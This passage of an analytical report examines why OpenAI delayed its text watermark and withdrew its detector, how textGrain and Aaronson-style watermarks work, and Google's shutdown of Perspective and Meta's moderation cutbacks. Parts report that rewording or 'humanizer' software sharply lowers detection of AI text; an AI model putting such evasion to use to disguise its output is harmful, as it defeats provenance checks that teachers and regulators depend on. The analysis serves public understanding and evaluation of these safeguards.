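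For text, OpenAI promised only research. The same sentence continues with the commitment on audio and visual content, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the two for a promise to replace the text detector.

Kelly and Times Higher Education, like Futurism, described the removal as quiet. A note on the old announcement is a reasonable way to reach people who look for the tool, but it doesn't help a teacher who used the detector in March and never went back, or the student whose essay it flagged. OpenAI did not advise schools on what to do about results they had already received.

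On the other hand, OpenAI gave a reason that was true and unflattering, when it could have written that the tool was an experiment that had run its course. But this candour did the company little harm, since anyone could already read the 26% figure further down the page. Admitting that people were making serious decisions with the tool would have been more damaging, because it raises the question of who had been harmed. OpenAI left this out of the notice and disclosed it months later, in a case study about images.

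That omission is moderate evidence that concern for reputation shaped the notice's wording, but not that it motivated the shutdown itself. In the Partnership on AI case study, OpenAI openly listed "furthering OpenAI's position as a leader in ethical deployment" among its goals for image provenance.

### Text detectors then and now

By the time OpenAI withdrew its detector, researchers had found that such tools were biased against non-native English writers, a more troubling problem than low accuracy. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least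 one detector.

The likely cause is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 12%.

The OpenAI tool in this study was the old GPT-2 detector, so the results aren't evidence of why OpenAI shut down its 2023 detector. Nobody seems to have measured how the 2023 detector performed on text by non-native writers. The closest evidence comes from Weber-Wulff and colleagues, who tested it on nine human-written documents that software had translated into English. It flagged none of them.

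Researchers still disagree about how general the bias is. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a median false positive rate across six experiments of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that subject matter and personal habits may explain some of the difference. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that Liang and colleagues used a small dataset, and cites evidence that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

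The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote without help. Nakajima and Mizuno gave one of them, Pangram, 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one. The share of AI text it caught depended heavily on which model wrote it. The table applies these results, and the two earlier ones for OpenAI's detector, to 1,000 texts, 200 of them written by AI.

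| Detector and test texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector, its own test set | 9% | 26% | 52 | 72 |
| OpenAI's detector, university coursework | 5% | 51% | 102 | 40 |
| Pangram, abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | 0.02% | 93.5% | 187 | fewer than 1 |
| Pangram, abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 0.02% | about 20% | about 40 | fewer than 1 |

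Detectors may perform differently on student essays than on published abstracts, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports similar results for admissions essays. Pangram and GPTZero produced very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when the researchers counted only the verdict "AI". When they also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted GPTZero's less confident ones, GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold.

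The performance reading holds for the tool OpenAI withdrew, but not for text detection in general. Other companies later built much better classifiers, and OpenAI has not released another, even though it knows its own models' writing better than anyone. In hindsight, this slightly strengthens the priority reading.

A careful company could still have stopped work on its detector, because people use detectors to make consequential decisions. Two-thirds of American teachers in a 2024 survey used them regularly, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). But a modern detector can't tell a student who had AI polish a draft from one who had AI write it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and had an AI model improve the prose. Pangram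 then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. When the researchers put AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, the two detectors flagged 4% or fewer. A student who openly uses AI to fix grammar may therefore run a greater risk of punishment than one who submits an AI-written essay and pays to disguise it.

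## OpenAI's text watermark, held back and then released in Europe

While OpenAI's public detector was missing most AI-written text, the company was developing a watermark that could be used to identify ChatGPT's writing far more reliably. The watermark was ready by about the summer of 2023, but OpenAI held it back. In October 2026 the company announced a newer text watermark for users in the European Union, where the law now required one.

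### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, as the law firm Cravath (2023) explains in a guide to watermarking. A text watermark changes how the system makes that draw.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on a safety project at OpenAI, designed a method that replaces the model's random draw with numbers that only look random. A secret key and the preceding words determine a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The system raises each number to the power of one divided by the token's probability and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is very" and the model gives "warm" a probability of 90% and "cold" 10%. If the numbers are 0.5 for "warm" and 0.8 for "cold",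 the results are about 0.46 and 0.11, so the system picks "warm". If the two words had been equally likely, it would have picked "cold". Over many keys, each word comes up as often as its probability implies, so readers notice nothing.

The detector uses the same key to work out the number that belonged to each token in a passage. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in text written by a person, but high numbers are more common in watermarked text because the system favoured them wherever more than one token was plausible. The detector converts each number *r* into a score of −ln(1 − *r*) and adds up the scores. On average, a token in unmarked text scores 1, while a token that the system chose from two equally likely candidates scores 1.5.

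Suppose 30% of the tokens in a passage come from such even choices and the model is certain of the rest. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens then scores 230 on average. But some unmarked passages also score high by chance, so the detector needs a threshold of about 234 to keep the false positive rate at 1%. It would catch only about two in five watermarked passages. At 400 tokens the average is 460 and the threshold about 448, so it would catch about seven in ten. Long passages are therefore easier to recognise, as are passages on subjects that leave the model free to choose its words.

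A drawback of Aaronson's method is that the same prompt can produce the same answer again and again, because the key and the preceding words determine the next word. In OpenAI's newer method, textGrain, the key only changes the probability of each possible next word. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, gave a simplified example in an interview with China Science Daily (2026). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys is still 50%. OpenAI sets a limit in advance, called an entropy budget, on how much randomness the key can remove.

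This makes the watermark harder to find, as *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves for the basic version of the method. A watermark depends on the model having some chance of picking a token other than its most likely one. As unedited passages get longer, Aaronson's method stays detectable if that chance shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. For textGrain, it has to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*, which is a stricter condition. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain is not, so the randomness does not explain the difference.

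Some critics worry instead about the quality of the writing. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so if the watermark changes a model's choice from "grey" to "overcast", the result may not be the best word. OpenAI tested textGrain on its Astra model and found no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks, though benchmarks may not detect small differences in style.

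### The 2024 disclosures

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a watermark for ChatGPT ready for about a year, and that staff had argued about it for roughly two years. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, as quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024).

The Journal's news was that OpenAI had finished the tool. The research wasn't secret, since Aaronson had said in late 2022 that OpenAI would present it in the coming months, and he lectured on it in August 2023. Going by the Journal's approximate dates, the watermark was ready, or nearly ready, when OpenAI withdrew its 2023 detector and promised only further research on text.

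The 99.9% rating in OpenAI's internal documents applied only when ChatGPT had produced enough new text. Justin Fisher, a commenter on Daily Nous, objected that nobody knew how much was "enough", and that it could be many books' worth. The objection is fair because almost any watermark will reach 99.9% on a long enough passage, and a student essay may be too short.

OpenAI had also studied what people thought of the idea. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the Journal's passage on two surveys from April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't". Some press coverage left out the condition about a rival, which matters for what happened later.

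OpenAI staff discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). They wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject. Without one, they feared for the company's "credibility as responsible actors". They were thus concerned about OpenAI's reputation, but this worry was a reason to do something about detection.

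OpenAI replied to the Journal's story by adding an update to a blog post from May, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It confirmed that the watermark existed and gave several reasons for caution:

- The watermark was highly accurate and held up against small changes such as paraphrasing, but it was much weaker against wholesale rewriting, which made it "trivial" for bad actors to get around.
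- It could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, especially non-native English speakers.
- Images, audio and video were widely considered riskier, so OpenAI had put them first.
- Even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. Signed metadata, which has no false positives, might be a better solution.

The update didn't mention the users who might leave.

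### Which reasons explain the shelving?

If one of these reasons had decided the matter on its own, OpenAI would not necessarily have kept the whole tool back.

Weakness against rewriting makes a watermark less useful, but it isn't much of a reason to withhold one, since plenty of people paste text without changing it. OpenAI was also more willing to accept the same weakness in images. In the original May post, the company said it was adding C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin, to images from DALL-E 3, and acknowledged that people could remove it.

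The stigma objection depends on who can use the detector. OpenAI could have marked the text and given the detector only to researchers, as it was doing with an image classifier that same year. Concern about false alarms also supports restricting the detector. Shelving the watermark altogether would be justified only if OpenAI believed it couldn't keep the detector restricted for long. That belief is plausible, because schools would have pressed for access, and teachers had already gone against OpenAI's advice by relying on the 2023 detector for serious decisions.

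Putting images and audio first would explain a delay, but its length would depend on how much work was left on the text watermark. There can't have been much if releasing it really meant pressing a button, although somebody would still have had to run the detector, vet applicants and deal with disputed results.

The survey of ChatGPT users best explains why OpenAI shelved the tool completely. People who don't want a watermark in their text may leave even if only a few researchers can read it. Willison thought the commercial reason was obvious, since users had several good models to choose from and a watermark would be "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the company that added one. The survey also suggests that OpenAI would change its mind once its rivals had to watermark their text too.

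This case is moderate evidence for the priority reading. The survey shows that OpenAI knew it might lose users, and the Journal reported that employees wavered between transparency and attracting and keeping users. Neither proves that concern about losing users decided the matter. Competition is also a weaker excuse because Google had already developed a text watermark for its Gemini model by August 2024 and was testing the detector.

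### Images and audio first

OpenAI released tools for images and audio before it released one for text. In OpenAI's own tests, its May 2024 image classifier recognised about 98% of images from DALL-E 3 and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images not made by AI. It did worse with images from other AI models, flagging 5 to 10% of them as OpenAI's. Research labs and journalism nonprofits could apply to use it.

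In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images. It also opened a website where anyone could check whether a picture came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the website and, in later updates, its extension to audio and the start of work on text.

| Date | Content | What OpenAI released | Who can check |
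|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Images | Classifier for DALL-E 3 images | Approved testers |
| May 2026 | Images | SynthID watermark and checking website | Anyone |
| July 31, 2026 | Audio | SynthID watermark, plus checks through OpenAI's API | Anyone |
| October 5, 2026 | Text | textGrain watermark, on by default only in the EU | Approved researchers and organisations |

The order of release fits what OpenAI said in 2024. But the image watermark came 21 months after that statement, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI held back a finished text watermark only because other formats came first. The release dates fit the EU's marking rules better. OpenAI extended its tools to audio two days before those rules took effect and to text two months after. It cited the law as its reason only for text, which it said it was adding "to comply with the EU AI Act".

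The text watermark also came with more restrictions. Rijo reported that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would mark eligible text for users in the EU over the following weeks. Businesses using OpenAI's API could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it was off by default. The detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation.

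OpenAI said it was keeping the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Li added that an open detector would help people who want to remove the watermark. Both concerns also apply to images, but OpenAI made its image detector open and attached warnings. Its developer guide, *Content provenance*, advises developers to have a person review important decisions and not to treat a missing signal as proof that a human made the file. OpenAI may have good reason to be stricter about text, because a wrong result about an essay can get a student punished, whereas one about a picture usually misleads its viewers.

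### How well the released watermark works

In tests on psychology texts, OpenAI detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages, with a 1% target for false positives. OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

Editing reduced detection far more. In OpenAI's test of 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% of unedited passages, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The table shows what those rates would mean for a school that checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words, 200 of them written by ChatGPT, if every ChatGPT essay was originally watermarked and the detector meets its 1% target.

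| Words changed | AI essays caught | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 184 | 8 | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 132 | 8 | 6% |
| 25% | 17% | 34 | 8 | 19% |

Even the last row is better than the 2023 detector, which would have been wrong about 58% of the essays it flagged. But eight honest students in 800 is still a lot for a school to accuse. Brookings, in a guide to AI detection, considers even a 1% false positive rate unlikely to be good enough for education. Assuming that all AI essays start with a watermark is also generous, because a student outside the EU gets unmarked text from ChatGPT by default, and each company's detector recognises only text from its own models.

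OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it had tested, including Google's, but published no figures for the comparison. The French AI company Mistral has since reported a much lower error rate. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which Mistral published in December 2026, gives detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's target. Mistral built its watermark on Aaronson's type of method and restored variety by switching among several secret keys. The two companies used different test texts, so the figures don't prove that Mistral's watermark is better, but they do suggest that error rates lower than OpenAI's are possible.

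OpenAI seems to have released a text watermark before solving the problems it described in 2024. The released watermark loses more than a quarter of its detections when a tenth of the words change, so it still had the weakness OpenAI had given as a reason for holding back the earlier one. OpenAI had called the earlier watermark effective against paraphrasing, but it never published test results for that method, so outsiders can't compare the two properly.

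### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market were due to have until December 2 to comply. OpenAI made its announcement in October, between the two dates.

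The Act doesn't specify a technique, but an accompanying Code of Practice gives details for companies that sign it. Under the final version, as summarised by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), companies should use at least two techniques in most cases because no single one is reliable enough. They must add an invisible watermark to everything except text shorter than 200 tokens. They must also add signed metadata where the format allows it, which free-form text doesn't. One of OpenAI's reasons for waiting in 2024 was that metadata was a promising alternative to a text watermark, but it doesn't work for ordinary text that people copy and paste.

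A study for the European Commission (2026) called the existing techniques for marking text promising, but European officials didn't claim that the technology was mature. The study assessed the techniques on five criteria, including accessibility, meaning how easily people can check a text and understand the result. OpenAI's watermark does poorly on accessibility as long as most people can't use the detector.

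OpenAI supported the Code and said it was working to extend its provenance measures to text as part of its commitments. A company that had held back a watermark for fear of losing users to rivals might well welcome a rule that also binds those rivals.

American law is weaker. The think tank CEPA notes that no federal law requires watermarks on AI content. But California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to embed origin information in AI-generated images, video and audio, though not in text. The state legislature had postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026, the same day as the European duty. That summer, OpenAI opened its image and audio checks to the public but kept its text detector restricted. This overlap with California's requirements could be a coincidence, but the image and audio tools may not have been purely voluntary.

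Anthropic responded to the same European law by marking Claude's output worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports. Claude models launched since August 2 support marking from the start, and the watermark applies to all their text, including text that customers generate through Anthropic's API or other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it is working on the older models. OpenAI could therefore have watermarked text outside the EU without being the only company to do so. It said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

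### Were the objections sound?

The release makes OpenAI's earlier objections look weak in one respect. The company added a watermark but kept the detector away from teachers and employers. If this arrangement protects non-native speakers, it could have done so in 2024, since nothing in the record suggests that it was impossible then.

On the other hand, OpenAI's compliance with the law doesn't mean it thinks the law is wise. The company still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and its test results support this. EU lawmakers may have required a tool that does little to catch people who edit the text and poses some risk to honest users.

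People outside the company share the worry about stigma. Li said that text gets a watermark even if ChatGPT only polished a sentence or two, and that the detector can't tell how much of a passage a person wrote. Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* that even perfect detection might reveal little about how much a human author contributed intellectually. But Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, thinks people are wrong to fear that a watermark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI. Whether he is right will depend largely on what schools and employers do with positive results once they can get them.

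The objections were good reasons to restrict the detector, which OpenAI has done, but weaker reasons to leave ChatGPT's text unmarked for three years. Fear of losing users explains the delay better. That fear also fits OpenAI's decision to turn the watermark on by default only where its competitors had to use one, and to leave it off in the United States, where they didn't.

OpenAI started with the EU because of the law. Concern for non-native English speakers is unlikely to have been the reason, since most people in the EU who write in English learned it as a second language. Outside the EU, where the decision was its own, OpenAI kept its 2024 default.

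## Google's Perspective service for scoring toxic comments, closing in 2026

Google will switch off Perspective, its free service for scoring toxic comments, on December 31, 2026. It says that demand has fallen and that the team behind the service has moved on to other problems. It does not blame poor accuracy, which was OpenAI's stated reason for withdrawing its text detector in 2023. Since Google admits that its priorities have changed, outsiders can focus on whether demand really fell and what the people who relied on Perspective will lose.

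### How Perspective scores a comment

Perspective is an API, a service that other programs call over the internet. A newspaper's website sends it a reader's comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1, estimating how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one likely to make you leave a discussion, as Nieman Lab (2017) reported at the launch.

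A high score means that a comment is probably toxic, not that it is very toxic, so a crude but mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Each website picks its own threshold, often between 0.5 and 0.7. When a comment scores above it, the website might warn the commenter, hide the comment or send it to a moderator. Jigsaw advised against letting the software moderate alone, because it would always make some mistakes.

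*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw trained the main model. At least ten paid workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label and trained a neural network to predict the label from the words. The New York Times also shared 16 million comments that its staff had moderated. Jigsaw used these for a separate set of scores, including one for how likely a moderator was to reject a comment.

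Perspective's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common toxic comments are on a forum. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a set, the same score would mean a chance of about 11% on a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, because the odds of 7 to 3 have to be multiplied by 5/95.

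### From comment sections to language models

Jigsaw employee CJ Adams recalled in Community Signal's *Machine Learning by Communities, for Communities* that Jigsaw began the research in about 2015. Rieder and Skop trace the idea to a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the video game world. Jigsaw built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in February 2017, testing it with the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia.

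The New York Times could open only about 10% of its articles to comments because its 14 moderators had to get through about 12,000 comments a day. It planned to raise that share to 25% by using Perspective to sort the submissions, Fortune (2017) reported. Other customers also reported benefits. Jigsaw (2021) said in a press release that toxic messages had fallen by 20% on the gaming platform FACEIT and that Cofina, a Portuguese media company, needed 60% less human moderation. Google chose these examples for publicity, so they probably aren't typical, but publishers clearly found the tool useful.

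AI companies then found another use for Perspective. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. A tester has a model continue each opening, then sends the continuations to Perspective for scoring. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering on Perspective, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that this had become the standard test of toxicity and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. Developers could also score their training data with Perspective and remove the toxic parts before training a model.

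Jigsaw's engineers noticed the new customers from sudden spikes in traffic. In an interview that OODA Loop excerpted, Vasserman described companies arriving with "millions or billions of pieces of text" to score within a day or a week. She was wary of this use because Jigsaw had designed the tool for conversations between people. tedlistens quotes her in *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI* as saying that "we kind of have to be a little bit careful" about it.

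### The closure notice

Google had e-mailed users about the closure by January 8, 2026, when a GitHub user posted the message in *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026). Under Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, existing users could keep using the service until the end of the year, but Jigsaw stopped considering requests for new access or higher limits in February. It offered no help with moving to another tool.

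Jigsaw gave two reasons for closing Perspective. AI had advanced, so "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and Jigsaw's mission was changing "to address new challenges". By giving the second reason, Jigsaw openly acknowledged that its priorities had changed. In *Building for Agency in the AI Era*, Jigsaw describes the new mission and says it is "doubling down on civic conversations". It had used AI to run a town hall for the residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and was planning a national conversation for the 250th anniversary of the United States.

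In April 2024, Jigsaw was still adding experimental scores for helpful and constructive comments, according to Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024). Jigsaw announced the closure 21 months later.

Both reasons are convenient for Google, since neither requires it to admit that anything was wrong with Perspective. But Google gave users almost a year to prepare, which OpenAI did not do for users of its detector. If Google had wanted people to forget an inconvenient product, it would have had little reason to keep it running that long.

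### Has demand fallen?

Perspective was heavily used, according to Google's own figures. In February 2021, Jigsaw said that the service was processing 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, an undated page still online in 2026, puts it at almost two billion a day, from over 1,000 partners in 18 languages. If that figure is recent, traffic had nearly quadrupled in about five years. But it may describe an earlier peak, so the two figures don't prove that demand was still growing when Google decided to close the service.

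The number of requests is also a poor measure of how many customers want a tool. An AI company that scores a billion texts in a week adds about 140 million requests a day, more than a quarter of Perspective's daily traffic in 2021, so traffic could rise even as newspapers and forums leave.

Some Perspective users were leaving. Discourse, which makes forum software, used to offer a Perspective plugin. In a Discourse support thread, before anyone had mentioned the closure, someone replied that "our customers" instead used a feature based on a language model, which could do everything the plugin did and adapt to each community's character. A forum manager objected that Gemini Flash 2.0, one of Google's language models, wasn't good enough for their community, and somebody advised trying a newer version. This is one company's experience, but it fits Google's explanation well. A general-purpose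 model can follow a forum's own rules, whereas Perspective applies the same definition of toxicity everywhere.

Researchers also used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic literature and found 241 papers that used or studied it.

| How the paper used Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| To test language models | 61 |
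| To measure online discussion in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The survey shows that researchers relied on the service, but not whether demand fell, because its total combines papers from nearly a decade. Google's claim is plausible for websites that can use a language model instead, but unproven for other users. Google hasn't published the number of active users for each year, which would settle the question.

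### Scores that changed without notice

Perspective had serious faults, and outsiders had measured several of them years before the closure. One was that Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. It posted some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested how this affected published results. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, more than two years after the dataset's creators had scored them. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

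They then rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on toxicity and other measures. HELM had been running for only about six months, but its organisers had scored each model when they added it, so older models had older scores. Rescoring the same output changed the results of 13 models on the main measure and shifted 24 places in the ranking. An OpenAI model called text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

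The newer scores may well have been more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to remove bias. But a researcher who compared a new AI model's score with an older model's published score could mistake an update to Perspective for progress in AI safety.

### German tweets and the word "gay"

A second fault was Perspective's bias against some groups and languages. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because "gay" appeared mostly in abusive training comments, so the model associated the word itself with toxicity. Jigsaw added Wikipedia articles that used such words harmlessly to the training data, published the failure, and ran a public competition to find better solutions. Hartmann and colleagues call that rare among commercial providers. They also cite later studies in which Perspective still too often flagged African-American English and slurs reclaimed by minorities.

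Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found a similar problem with German. They scored more than a million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and got a median toxicity score of 0.132, compared with 0.026 for Italian tweets on the same subject. To check whether German speakers had just been ruder about vaccines, the researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and scored them again. The median for the German tweets fell to 0.012.

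Translation can soften an insult, which might explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because translating the Italian tweets barely changed their scores. In a separate sample, more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries were one of a few values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests an error inside the model. Nogara and colleagues estimated that a website using Perspective would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. They couldn't find the cause because Google didn't let outsiders inspect the model.

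### Research that went further than the tool

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers made these faults worse by using Perspective for things it was never meant to measure. Some studies treated its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. A rude comment about a film is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but isn't hate speech, and a politely worded attack on an ethnic group may be hate speech but get a low score.

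One study they cite compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. At the best possible threshold, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets caught, and a perfect tool would score 1. If the two shares were equal, about two of every three flags would be wrong, and the tool would miss about two of every three uncivil tweets.

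The most worrying part of their argument is about language models, because developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to test the finished models. If Perspective wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in African-American English, the filter removes them and the model learns less about how those speakers write. In testing, the model is then rated less toxic if it avoids African-American English than if it uses the dialect harmlessly, so the test favors the same omission that the filter caused.

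Vasserman acknowledged the first half of this problem in the Tech Brew interview. She warned that developers could easily remove too much text and leave a model unable to talk about some identities. She said Jigsaw tested Perspective for this kind of bias.

Hartmann and colleagues didn't measure how much damage the whole loop had done to any particular chatbot. They call their work a position paper and say this part rests on qualitative evidence. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be just as bad. In one comparison on real-world data, Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech but still beat the academic models.

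### What Google leaves behind

Google has named no replacement for Perspective. In the notice, Jigsaw mentions only "various tools" that Perspective inspired, and it lists no successor among its current projects. Google also offers ShieldGemma, a family of publicly downloadable models that check text against a written policy. ShieldGemma could do some of the same work, but Google hasn't presented it as a substitute.

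Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives and found that none offers both fixed versions and a clear account of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its makers warn that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so anyone who switches to it would still depend on a company's decisions.

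Switching also changes which comments get through. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Neil Fasching and a colleague compared seven systems, including Perspective, and found that some flagged hate speech that others accepted. A newspaper that hides every comment scoring above 0.7 can't carry that threshold over to a new tool. Its staff will have to test the replacement on old comments, choose a new threshold and accept that some readers' comments will be treated differently than before. A large publisher can pay for that work more easily than a volunteer-run forum.

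Researchers can no longer repeat or extend studies that relied on Perspective. Somebody who has tracked toxicity in political debate since 2018 can't add 2027 to the series, because a different tool would give different scores even if the debate stayed the same. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can compare future tools against this fixed set of results, but they can't use it to score new texts or recover the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given.

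Only Google can offer more than that, by releasing the model. Hartmann and colleagues asked it to publish the models for each language and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled comments, arguing that this would cost very little. They point to Meta, which in 2022 handed its testing platform Dynabench to MLCommons, a nonprofit, instead of closing it. There is no sign that Google has published the models or the instructions. It may have legal reasons to hesitate, since some of the training data came from newspapers, but that would be less of an obstacle to publishing the labelling instructions.

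### Who is to blame?

The evidence of faults doesn't explain why Google retired Perspective, though it would justify doing so, at least for Perspective's use as a measuring instrument in research. Google had known about some of the faults since 2017, and for years it responded by retraining the model and adding languages. If accuracy had been the reason, Google would have had cause to warn people against relying on the old scores, but the notice contains no such warning. Poor performance is therefore a weak explanation for the closure, except in the limited sense that newer models can do the job better.

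A second view is that Google dropped a public service because it earned nothing. Jigsaw never charged for Perspective, and the computers and engineers cost money. But Google had never expected to make money from it directly, and it benefited in other ways. By default, it stored the comments that websites submitted, and it could use Perspective to test its own language models. Lucas Dixon, formerly Jigsaw's chief scientist, told Rieder and Skop that "a healthy internet is a good internet for Google", because the alternative was that everyone moved to closed platforms. Google hasn't said whether cost played a part. The evidence supports a change of priority, and the financial motive is a reasonable guess.

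Google also often closes products. Ogden's *Google Graveyard* lists 307 that the company has closed or plans to close, most of them unrelated to safety. The list doesn't show how many products survived, so it can't give a closure rate, but a free tool from a small experimental unit was always at risk. Even a company that cared a great deal about online abuse might have closed Perspective after better methods arrived. The closure alone is therefore modest evidence about Google's general commitment to safety, but good evidence that Google now cares less about Perspective.

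Hartmann and colleagues put much of the blame on their own field. Researchers built a free corporate product into their benchmarks and kept using it after they knew its problems. Rieder and Skop had warned in 2021 that services like Perspective could make publishers dependent on Google. This reliance explains why the closure does so much damage, but it doesn't excuse Google from helping to limit that damage. Jigsaw encouraged researchers to use Perspective and benefited from their work on its faults. Google could still release what it can of the model after the service ends, which would be better evidence of its good faith than anything in the notice.

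## Meta's cutback of automated content detection, 2025

Meta has published more about the effects of its withdrawal than OpenAI or Google has about theirs. In January 2025, Meta cut back its automated detection of harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram. It has since reported several times on how many posts it removes by mistake and how much harmful content users see.

### What Meta changed

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes on January 7, 2025, in a video called *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. In the United States, Meta replaced its outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also narrowed its automated detection worldwide. Classifiers would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations of Meta's rules, but the company would rely more on user reports for lesser violations. Meta cut back its searches for violence and incitement,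 hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. Meta said it would still hide bullying automatically for teenagers.

On the same day, Meta also loosened its content rules. Its new hateful conduct policy allows users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, as Schneider (2025) noted in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*.

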